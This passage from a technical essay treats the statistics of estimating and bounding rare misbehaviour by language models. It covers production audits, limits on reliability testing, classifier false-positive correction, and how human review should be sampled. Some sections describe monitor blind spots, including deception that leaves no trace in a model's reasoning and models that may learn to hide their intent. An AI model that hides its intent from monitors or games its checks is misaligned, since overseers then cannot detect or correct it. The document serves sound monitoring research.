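| 28.6 | 2,860 | 20 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 14 | 89% |
| 13.8 | 1,380 | 9.7 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 7 | 17% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.7 | Practically zero |

Most of the threshold comes from requiring ten occurrences before the audit can identify a new type. If one occurrence were enough, the expected count would need to be only 5.3, and the threshold would be 0.76 in 100,000. The assumed number of types affects the threshold much less. Allowing for a hundred types instead of ten would raise it only to about 3.4 in 100,000.

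The audit may well miss some types that occur ten times, because ten cases among 700,000 conversations are easy to overlook, particularly when nobody has yet defined what to look for. If the audit had a 90% chance of recognizing a type that occurred ten times or more, it would miss a given type at the threshold more than 10% of the time, which is more than twice the error that the study allows for all ten types together.

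Little evidence supports the assumption. In a retrospective check, the audit recognized calculator hacking, the one significant new misbehavior that Williams and colleagues know of in this series of models. They call this limited evidence because it concerns only one behavior, and a relatively common one. At the rate later measured for GPT-5.4, calculator hacking would appear about 246 times in 700,000 conversations, so finding it is weak evidence that an audit would detect a behavior that appears only ten times. A more convincing test would be to plant ten examples of each of several unfamiliar behaviors in a large sample and count how many of the behaviors the audit finds.

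If the audit detects each occurrence with a probability of one half and needs ten detections to identify a type of behavior, the expected count would have to be 40, and the threshold would double to 5.7 in 100,000. More data can make up for missed occurrences, but not for behavior that the audit can never detect, such as deception that leaves no trace in the model's written reasoning.

Whether a behavior reaches the threshold also depends on how finely the auditors divide behaviors into types. Three related failures that each occur in 1.5 of 100,000 responses would fall below the threshold if counted separately, but a single category combining them would be well above it, at 4.5 per 100,000.

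The audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new type of behavior, as Williams and colleagues had predicted. If their assumptions hold, this is good evidence against a new behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses, but it is no evidence about one that occurs once in a million.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same difficulty decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

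Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. The first failure would take more than a million years to appear if testers ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

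Stopping at the first failure would also be a weak test. If the passing mark is set so that an acceptable system fails the test only 5% of the time, a system ten times worse than required would pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to 1–2%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Testing autonomous vehicles poses the same problem. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that these vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Test fleets would need decades or even centuries to drive that far.

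Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, setting an upper limit at that rate takes 300 million miles without a fatal accident. According to *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*, an article from the industry advocacy group NetChoice, Waymo's vehicles have driven 220.6 million miles with passengers and no human driver. Evidence on this scale is available only because Waymo put its cars into service before it had that evidence.

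Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run one on thousands of machines at once. Butler and Finelli acknowledge a similar exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to process it in a test, could meet their aircraft standard after 16 days of testing. For a language model, the constraint is therefore the number of responses the developer can afford to generate and check. Three million responses are feasible. For a behavior that occurs once in ten billion interactions, the developer would need 30 billion responses without the behavior, or 25 years of the example's traffic.

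If testers find a failure after 2 million interactions and the developer retrains the model to fix it, those interactions only show how the old model behaved, and the retrained model may behave differently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce new faults, and that running the repaired software for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't.

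### Combining tests with other evidence

The usual reply is that nobody evaluates a system from tests alone. Developers also know how they built it, how similar systems behaved, and what safeguards surround it. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no prior knowledge. After *n* hours without a failure, this observer should give a probability of

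*n*/(*n* + *t*)

that the next *t* hours will also be free of failures. The same formula applies to interactions. After 100 million clean interactions, the chance of another clean month in the running example is 50%. After 10,000 clean tests, it is 0.01%.

More than one prior can represent a lack of knowledge, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different choices can lead to conflicting recommendations. The formula above assumes that, before any testing, all rates are equally plausible. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of a clean month after 10,000 clean tests is about 1%, a hundred times higher than the formula gives. The paper recommends using the information actually available and argues that deliberately cautious assumptions can backfire in later calculations.

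Real prior knowledge can be treated as additional testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, an observer's prior beliefs can be worth *b* clean interactions, which makes the upper limit 3/(*b* + *n*) after *n* clean interactions. If a developer has run 100,000 clean tests and wants to claim a rate below one in a million, its prior beliefs must be worth another 2.9 million. Almost the entire claim then depends on the prior, so a skeptic will ask what the prior is based on.

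One possible source is the previous model's record. But the new model may differ in ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Another is the developer's overall record. If the developer's last five models all met the requirement and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet it is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, before any testing. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such evidence with tests helps, but not dramatically.

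Prior evidence can be much stronger if it gives a reason why the behavior should never occur. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a permission system makes a forbidden action impossible, and that if the developer is wrong, the action occurs once in 10,000 interactions. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the developer is wrong falls from 10% to about 4%, and after 100,000 clean tests it is negligible. If the action would instead occur once in a million interactions, 10,000 clean tests lower the probability only from 10% to 9.9%. Clean tests are strong evidence only against faults that they had a good chance of revealing.

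Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) about two decades after the first paper. They argue that good engineering practice is often evidence that the software has no relevant fault, but doesn't support any particular failure rate above zero. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had read into their earlier work. The lowest rate one can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests.

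Safety standards deal with the remaining uncertainty in different ways. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while recognizing that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Under British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, engineers were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and had to add separate safety mechanisms where they needed a lower failure rate. A developer could similarly require a person's approval before an agent deletes anything, instead of trying to prove that unwanted deletions almost never happen.

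Faster computers have since made very large tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the doubt then shifts to whether the test environment is realistic and whether the *oracle*, the procedure that decides if each output is correct, can be trusted. For language models the oracle is usually a classifier, and 3 million results with no detected event support an upper limit of one in a million only if the classifier would have detected the event had it occurred.

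## Correcting for classifier errors when the behavior is rare

If a behavior occurs once in a million interactions, a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand event-free interactions produces about a thousand false flags for every event. A developer can subtract the expected number of false flags from the total, but when the behavior is this rare, the accuracy of the result depends almost entirely on how precisely the developer knows the expected number.

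### Precision at a low base rate

A classifier's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of true events that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of event-free interactions that it flags. Many papers instead report the *specificity*, 1 − *f*.

At a base rate *p*, correctly flagged events make up a share *ps* of all interactions, and false flags make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The *precision*, which is the share of flagged interactions that truly contain the event, is therefore

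precision = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the classifier in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag about 90 of the month's 100 events and about 100,000 of the other 99,999,900 interactions. Its precision would be 90 ÷ 100,090, or about 0.09%, so a person would have to read about 1,100 flagged interactions, on average, to find one event.

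Perfect sensitivity would add only ten true flags. Reducing the false-positive rate helps far more:

| False-positive rate | False flags a month | True flags a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The classic account of this problem comes from computer security, where intrusion detection systems search logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that records a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by two attacks. Even if the system caught all 20, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. Based on studies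 of industrial control rooms, Axelsson thought most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

Precision also depends on the data used to measure it. The classifier in the running example would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set where half the cases contain the event. OpenAI's deception monitor had a precision of 81% on the company's test set, and it would have the same precision in production only if deception were about as common there and honest responses were about as easy to recognize.

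True and false flags are equally common when *p* is about *f*/*s*, which is one in 900 for this classifier. Below roughly that rate, false flags outnumber true ones, and uncertainty about how many are false obscures the true events. This rate is the classifier's *false-positive floor*, and the behavior in the running example is about a thousand times rarer.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts from the flagged rate, *q*:

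*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*).

Solving for the base rate gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

The formula requires a classifier that flags a larger share of events than of event-free interactions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes this condition as performing better than random guessing.

In the running example, the expected flagged rate is 0.10009%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of one in a million. But if the classifier's false-positive rate is really 0.101% and the developer still subtracts 0.1%, the estimate becomes about 1,200 events a month instead of 100. If the false-positive rate is really 0.099%, the estimate is about −1,000 events.

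A negative estimate means the classifier flagged fewer interactions than the developer expected from false flags alone. The assumed false-positive rate may be too high for this traffic, or the month may have had unusually few false flags by chance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set negative estimates to zero. This is reasonable for a single published figure, but averaging such figures over many months would overstate the rate.

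This can happen even if the developer knows the false-positive rate exactly. The monthly number of false flags has a standard deviation of about 316, which gives the corrected estimate a standard error of about 350 events. About 39% of monthly estimates would be negative, and replacing them with zero would raise the long-run average from 100 events to nearly 200. Keeping the negative estimates would make the average correct, but the developer would need about 103 years of traffic to reduce its standard error to 10% of the true count.

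### How many labeled negatives it takes

The developer has to estimate the false-positive rate from *labeled negatives*, interactions that people have judged to be event-free. Suppose the classifier flags none of 3,000 labeled negatives. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 100,000 false flags a month. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million labeled negatives without a false flag, and even then there could be as many false flags as events.

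Labeling 3 million random interactions by hand would largely remove the need for the classifier, because the sample would contain three events on average. If the classifier does make mistakes, far more labels are needed. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would take about 1.2 billion labeled negatives to reduce the standard error to 100 events a month, and that error would still be as large as the true count.

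Some negatives need no human labels. If the event is a false report that a failed job succeeded, every interaction without a failed job is event-free, and software can often identify those interactions from error codes. Similarly, Williams and colleagues knew that their conversations came from production, so the 5.38% that a detector labeled as tests were false positives. But these negatives may be unusually easy to classify. A classifier is more likely to err on a job that succeeded after several failed attempts than on a request for a recipe, so a false-positive rate measured on recipes would be too low.

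The flagged rate also sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If a better classifier flags only 150 of the month's 100 million interactions, at most 150 flags are false, however few negatives people have labeled. All 150 could be false, so someone has to read them. If 90 turn out to be events and the sensitivity is 90%, the developer can estimate 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 events without estimating the false-positive rate. For rare behaviors, checking the flags is therefore usually better than subtracting an assumed number of false ones, although 100,000 flags would be too many to read in full.

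### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A public dispute in 2020 centered on the same arithmetic. That April, Stanford University researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for the test's errors and the makeup of the sample, the researchers estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county's residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of confirmed cases.

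The estimate relied on a specificity of 99.5%, because the test had given 2 false positives among 401 samples without antibodies. The exact 95% confidence interval for that false-positive rate runs from 0.06% to 1.8%. A rate of 1.5%, which is within the interval, could have produced all 50 positive results even if none of the people tested had been infected.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, estimated the test's error rates and the infection rate together. With the original data, the range of plausible infection rates in the sample extended almost to zero.

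The Stanford team later assembled 13 sets of negative samples, with 16 false positives in 3,324 tests. If all 13 sets had the same underlying false-positive rate, the correction would give an infection rate of about 1.2% in the sample, clearly above zero. But one set had no false positives in 1,102 tests, while another had 2 in 31. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed the false-positive rate to vary between sets, the intervals were too wide to assess the survey's claims about unreported infections.

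Language-model traffic can vary in the same way. Suppose a classifier's false-positive rate is 0.1% overall but 0.3% on coding sessions, which make up 10% of traffic. If coding grows to 11% of traffic, the classifier will produce about 2,200 more false flags a month. A developer who still subtracts 0.1% would report about 2,500 additional events, even though the model's behavior had not changed.

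### Carrying the uncertainty through

An interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in all three inputs. With *n* interactions, *m*₀ labeled negatives and *m*₁ labeled events, the approximate variance that Lee and colleagues use is

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s* − *f*)².

Suppose people have labeled 3,000 negatives, of which the classifier flagged three, and 100 events, of which it flagged 90. Each input then contributes the following error to the estimate for the running example:

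| Source of uncertainty | Standard error, in events a month |
|---|---|
| Chance variation in the month's flags | 350 |
| False-positive rate, from 3,000 negatives | 64,000 |
| Sensitivity, from 100 events | 3 |

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Labeling more events or running the classifier on more traffic would make practically no difference.

Simulation is another way to combine the uncertainties. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for the sensitivity and specificity, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

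That procedure fails if the judge makes no mistakes on the labeled negatives, because every simulated false-positive rate is then zero and the interval omits the largest source of uncertainty. Drawing the rate from the Jeffreys distribution avoids this. If the judge raises no false flags on 3,000 negatives, the distribution's 95% interval extends up to about 0.08%, or 84,000 false flags a month.

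The adjustment in Lee and colleagues' interval has a different weakness. It adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label to the negatives, which improves intervals for small samples. But if the classifier labels all 3,000 negatives correctly, the imaginary wrong label alone implies about 33,000 false flags a month. The choice of adjustment can therefore affect the estimate more than the data do when the false positive rate is near zero.

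### Corrections for language-model judges

Researchers have tested these corrections on language-model judges mostly where the outcome is common, such as whether an answer is correct. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labeled ones. Intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where false positives and false negatives canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

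The correction was also tested on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human labels for calibration, it removed most of the bias in six models' estimated win rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but they are useless for estimating the rate of a behavior that occurs once in a million interactions.

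Human labels can also measure the rate directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and the corrected estimate never had a lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. By their condition for large samples, correcting the classifier in the running example gives a lower variance than human labels alone only when the base rate is above about 0.14%. At a base rate of one in a million, people would learn more by labeling random interactions and ignoring the classifier.

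*Prediction-powered inference* is an alternative that uses a random sample labeled by both people and the judge. It takes the share of all traffic that the judge flagged and subtracts the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate in the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples this estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get.

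Their formulas show what happens at one in a million. Suppose people label 10,000 random interactions, and the developer somehow knows that the classifier's sensitivity is 90%:

| Method | Standard error, in events a month |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 35,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 32,000 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1,000 |
| Human labels alone | 1,000 |

The best weight for the classifier is about 0.0009, nearly the same as the classifier's precision. PPI++ therefore does well by barely using the classifier's output, but its error is still ten times the true count.

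The methods also need different calibration data. Prediction-powered inference needs labeled examples in which events are as common as in the traffic. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that it became biased when the two rates differed, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased as long as the judge's error rates were the same in the labeled examples and the traffic. This makes the correction useful for rare behaviors, because developers have to add extra events to the labeled examples to measure the judge's sensitivity.

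Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking *Youden's J*, which is *s* − *f*, before trusting a correction. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. When judges graded one model's answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for another, and the corrected intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. In one comparison, reusing error rates across two models reversed the sign of the estimated difference between them.

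A high J does not guarantee high precision when the behavior is rare. The classifier in the running example has a J of 0.899, better than any that Fiedler reports for these judges, yet fewer than one in a thousand of its flags are true events. A classifier that finds half the events but wrongly flags only one interaction in ten million has a J of 0.5 and a precision of 83%.

### Events that the classifier misses

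Reading every flagged interaction removes the false positives but doesn't reveal the events the classifier missed. In the running example, the classifier misses ten events among almost 100 million unflagged interactions. If people read 3,000 of these interactions and found no events, the upper limit on missed events would still be about 100,000.

A classifier can be right about almost all the interactions it leaves unflagged and still have low sensitivity. Axelsson notes that when attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm almost always means that there was no attack, however poor the detector. In the running example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9999% of interactions.

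Developers therefore often measure sensitivity on synthetic cases, such as transcripts that a person or another model has written to contain the event. Suppose a classifier catches 95 of 100. The exact interval for its sensitivity is 89% to 98%, but this covers only chance variation among cases of the same kind. Cases written from the definition may be more obvious than those in real traffic. If the classifier catches only 45% of real events, it will flag 45 of the 100 in the running example, and a developer who assumes 95% sensitivity will report about 47 events.

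If the developer tests the classifier only on real cases that the classifier itself flagged, it will appear to catch every one. User complaints, incident reports and unrelated searches of the logs can supply cases that it could have missed. The developer can also edit real transcripts to include more and less subtle examples of the behavior, and publish the classifier's sensitivity at each level of subtlety.

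Without a credible estimate of the classifier's sensitivity, the number of confirmed events is only a minimum. For example, if Anthropic's monitoring caught one in ten cases of clear dishonesty, its limit of 0.0002% for earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview would rise to 0.002%.

Deception is also hard to measure because the evidence may exist only in the model's written reasoning. To test how much access to the reasoning matters, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and compared the resulting rates of misaligned behavior with those in production. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

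This is weak evidence that graders don't need the reasoning. The production rates used for comparison also came from a grader, so the comparison missed deception that left no trace in the reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, omit important steps or learn to hide their intent. The measured rate could then fall even if the behavior stayed just as common.

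Human labels can't correct for events that leave no visible evidence in the logs if the labelers read the same logs as the classifier. Suppose 50 of the 100 events leave no such evidence. People will label the logs of those 50 as event-free, so the classifier's measured sensitivity of 90% will apply only to the other 50. The classifier will flag 45 events, and dividing by 0.9 will give a corrected count of 50, with no sign that half the events are missing.

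### What a second judge can repair

A second judge that rechecks the flags can remove many false ones. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 true flags and about 100 false ones, few enough for people to read.

Multiplying the two false-positive rates to get one in a million is valid only if the judges' mistakes are independent. Two judges that read the same incomplete log may both mistake an honest report for a fabrication because the log omits the test results. They may also misread an ambiguous definition in the same way. If just 1% of the original false flags come from mistakes that both judges make, about 1,000 of them will remain after the second check, and the precision will be 7% instead of 45%. Asking the same judge repeatedly removes only mistakes that vary from one run to the next.

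A second judge that sees only flagged interactions can't recover events the first judge missed, and it may reject some real ones. If the two judges' errors are independent, sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. Likewise, the second model that Zhang used to argue against severe flags could remove false alarms but not find severe cases that the original judge had missed.

Running both judges on all the traffic helps estimate how many events they miss. Suppose people check the flags and confirm 60 events from one judge and 50 from the other, with 40 in common. The first judge found 40 of the second judge's 50 events, which suggests a sensitivity of 80% and a total of 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 events. Ecologists use this method, *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that one judge is no more likely to find an event if the other found it. If there are another 25 events that neither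 judge can detect, the true total is 100 and the first judge's sensitivity is only 60%, but the overlap between the judges will be the same.

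## Dividing a human-review budget

People review logs either to find cases or to estimate a rate, and the two jobs need different samples. To find cases for engineers to study, reviewers should start with the interactions most likely to contain the event. To estimate a rate, they need a sample in which every interaction had a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) makes a similar distinction for test prompts. Active testing chooses examples to estimate a model's performance efficiently, while the paper's method chooses prompts to run again because they may hide failures that a quick first evaluation missed.

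Reviewers can't estimate the rate of an event by reading only the highest-scored cases. Suppose they read the 1,000 interactions from one month that the classifier scored highest, and confirm 60 events. The month then contains at least 60 events, but it could contain 6,000, because nobody has read the rest. The count can also rise when the model's behavior hasn't changed, since a better classifier might put 80 events in the top 1,000 instead of 60.

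### A two-stage screen

In the running example, the first classifier leaves 90 true flags and 100,000 false ones. One person reading a flag a minute would need about 208 working days to get through them. A second classifier can cut this down, and because it has to process only 0.1% of the traffic, it can be a larger and slower model that reads the whole session. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.5% of the false ones:

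| Stage | Events | Event-free interactions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| After the first classifier | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| After both classifiers | 81 | 500 | 14% |

People now have 581 cases to read, which takes one reviewer little more than a day. About one in seven is an event, but nine more events are lost.

The 0.5% has to be measured on the first classifier's false flags. A developer who measures it on random event-free interactions will probably get a figure that is too low, because the false flags are interactions that one classifier has already misclassified. If both classifiers make the same mistake on 2% of the false flags, people have to review 2,571 cases at 3% precision, more than four times as many as planned.

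Misses shared by both classifiers can make the estimate too high. Suppose there are 100 events, and the developer measures each classifier separately, finds that each catches 90% of events, and multiplies the two rates to get 81%. If both classifiers miss the same 10 subtle events, the second will keep all 90 true flags from the first, and dividing 90 by 0.81 gives an estimate of 111 events. The developer can avoid this error by running the same test cases through both stages and measuring the combined catch rate directly.

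### Sampling some interactions more heavily than others

Reviewers can estimate how many events the second classifier rejected by reading a random sample of the 99,509 flags it threw out. In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the interactions into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Each event that reviewers find gets an *inverse-probability weight*, which is one divided by its chance of selection. If reviewers read all 581 remaining cases and one in 70 of the rejected flags, each event they find counts once in the first group and 70 times in the second.

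*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the division of labels that gives the lowest standard error for a fixed total. For a stratum with *N* interactions and a rate *p*, the number of labels should be proportional to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its contents are hard to predict. With 2,000 labels for the flagged interactions, the calculation is:

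| Stratum | Size | Events | *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that passed the second classifier | 581 | 81 | 201 | 351 |
| Flags that the second classifier rejected | 99,509 | 9 | 946 | 1,649 |

The resulting estimate of the 90 flagged events has a standard error of 24. Dividing the labels in proportion to stratum size would put only 12 on the 581 cases and raise the standard error to 61. Reading all 581 cases and 1,419 of the rejected flags gives a standard error of 25, nearly the best possible, and engineers also get every case that passed the screen.

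The estimate behind these standard errors can take only a few, widely spaced values. A sample of 1,419 rejected flags has only a 12% chance of including any of the nine events, so the developer would report 81 flagged events in most months and 151 in most of the others. These estimates average to the true number, though no single month's estimate equals it.

Neyman's formula also requires rates that the developer doesn't know yet. If reviewers read 100 rejected flags as a pilot and find no events, the estimated rate is zero and the formula assigns that stratum no labels. Setting a minimum number of labels for every stratum prevents this.

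Experiments on common outcomes have found similar problems. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared sampling designs on data about which of two answers people prefer and whether cited evidence supports an answer. Unequal allocation sometimes reduced the error, but it increased the error where automatic scores were confident and human judgments still varied. They recommend starting by stratifying on the score, allocating labels in proportion to stratum size, and taking a weighted average of the human labels. That advice suits common outcomes, but for a rare behavior, proportional allocation wastes nearly all the labels, so the developer has to accept some of the risk of unequal allocation.

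Social media companies have used such designs for years to measure how often users see content that breaks the rules. Meta samples more heavily in parts of its service where violations are more common. At Pinterest, an image-sharing service, each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from the company's safety models (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). The system adds a small constant to the risk score so that low-scored items can still be selected. In three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6 to 11.

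Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Selecting items in proportion to their score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. When they used the score's fourth power instead, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few low-scored items with very large weights dominated the estimate, and the effective sample size fell to about 100.

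The weights protect the estimate when the score becomes less accurate. When the simulated score became much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. But at Pinterest, a language model supplies most of the labels, and the weights can't correct its mistakes. The simulated violations were also 5,000 times as common as the behavior in the running example.

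### Events among the unflagged interactions

The first classifier leaves almost 99.9 million interactions unflagged, and ten of them contain the event. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and find no events, the upper limit on missed events is still about 100,000, as calculated in the previous section. Lowering that limit to 100 requires reading about 3 million interactions without finding an event, which would take one reviewer 25 years at one interaction a minute. Lowering it to ten, the true number, requires reading 30 million.

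Neyman allocation doesn't solve the problem either. If it divides 10,000 labels among all the traffic, about 9,650 go to unflagged interactions, and the chance that any of those labels turns up an event is roughly one in a thousand. If one does, its weight adds more than 10,000 events to the estimate. Developers therefore rely on cheaper methods, each of which needs an assumption that they can't fully check against the data.

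One option is to divide the unflagged interactions by classifier score. Suppose 900,000 of them scored just below the threshold for a flag, and these contain eight of the ten missed events. If reviewers read 30,000 of these and find no events, the upper limit for the group is 90 missed events. Setting a similar limit for all unflagged traffic would take 100 times as many labels. The other 99 million interactions remain almost unexamined, so the result is useful only if the classifier gives most missed events a fairly high score. It may do so for borderline cases, but it may score a form of the behavior it doesn't recognize as low as an ordinary interaction.

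A developer can test the whole process at once, including the reviewers, by planting cases. It adds transcripts known to contain the event to the logs, without telling the reviewers which they are, and later removes them from the count. If reviewers confirm 146 of 200 planted cases, the sensitivity of the whole process is 73%, with an exact interval of about 66% to 79%. If they also confirm 73 real events, the estimated total number of real events is 73 ÷ 0.73 = 100. This estimate holds only if the planted cases are as hard to catch as the real ones.

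In the previous section's example, the two detectors found 60 and 50 events, with 40 in common, so capture–recapture gave an estimated total of 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75. The standard error from chance alone is only about three events, which makes the estimate look much more reliable than it is. If the detectors are two language models that find the same obvious cases, the estimate will be too low.

Detectors that use different evidence, such as a classifier and user complaints, can make the estimate too high. Users may complain mainly about failures they can see, while the classifier catches false reports that users believed. If the two lists of 60 and 50 then share only 20 events, the estimate is 150, even if the true total is 100. People also have to confirm every case on both lists, because false positives can inflate the estimate. Ten on each list, with none in common, would raise the original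 estimate from 75 to 70 × 60 ÷ 40 = 105.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in the previous section, uses a few human labels to correct many machine labels. In each application in the original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals that treated the machine's predictions as correct missed the true value. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the corrected estimate in a general form:

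estimate = λ × (average machine label on the unlabeled data) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on the labeled data.

The weight λ sets how much the machine labels count. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only human labels, and at λ = 1 it equals the basic method's estimate. For any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, even if the machine labels are biased.

How much work this saves depends on how well the machine labels predict the human ones. According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the machine labels explain. For a rare event and a classifier that answers yes or no, R² is approximately

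sensitivity × precision.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Precision | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 90% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Both classifiers in sequence | 81% | 14% | 11% |
| A much better classifier | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Estimating the rate in the running example with a typical error of 10% takes 100 million random human labels. The best classifier in the table, which wrongly flags only one interaction in ten million, cuts that by 81%, which still leaves 19 million.

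Recent applications to language models concern much more common outcomes. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna labeled sessions as successes or failures and was right 81.56% of the time. At a threshold of 0.1, the method needed about 70% fewer ground-truth labels but 8,943 sessions, compared with 3,045 when every label was correct. That threshold is 100,000 times the base rate in the running example. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) introduces GLIDE, a free software library for these methods, and reports substantial savings in a case study on evaluating agents. Chen and colleagues' simulations covered rates from 10% to 90%.

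Stratification can improve prediction-powered inference. Fisch and Maynez (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, expect the largest gains where the judge is more accurate on some kinds of data than on others. But if the developer has already used the judge's scores to form strata, using the same scores to correct the estimate adds little. When Liu and Zou divided the data into ten strata by score, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1–5% in their main comparisons.

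*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) directs human labels toward cases where the model is unsure and relies on the model's predictions where it is confident. Weighting each labeled case by the inverse of its selection probability keeps the estimate valid. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes prediction-powered inference as essentially the special case in which every item has the same chance of selection. It also warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the active method's estimates noisier and its intervals wider.

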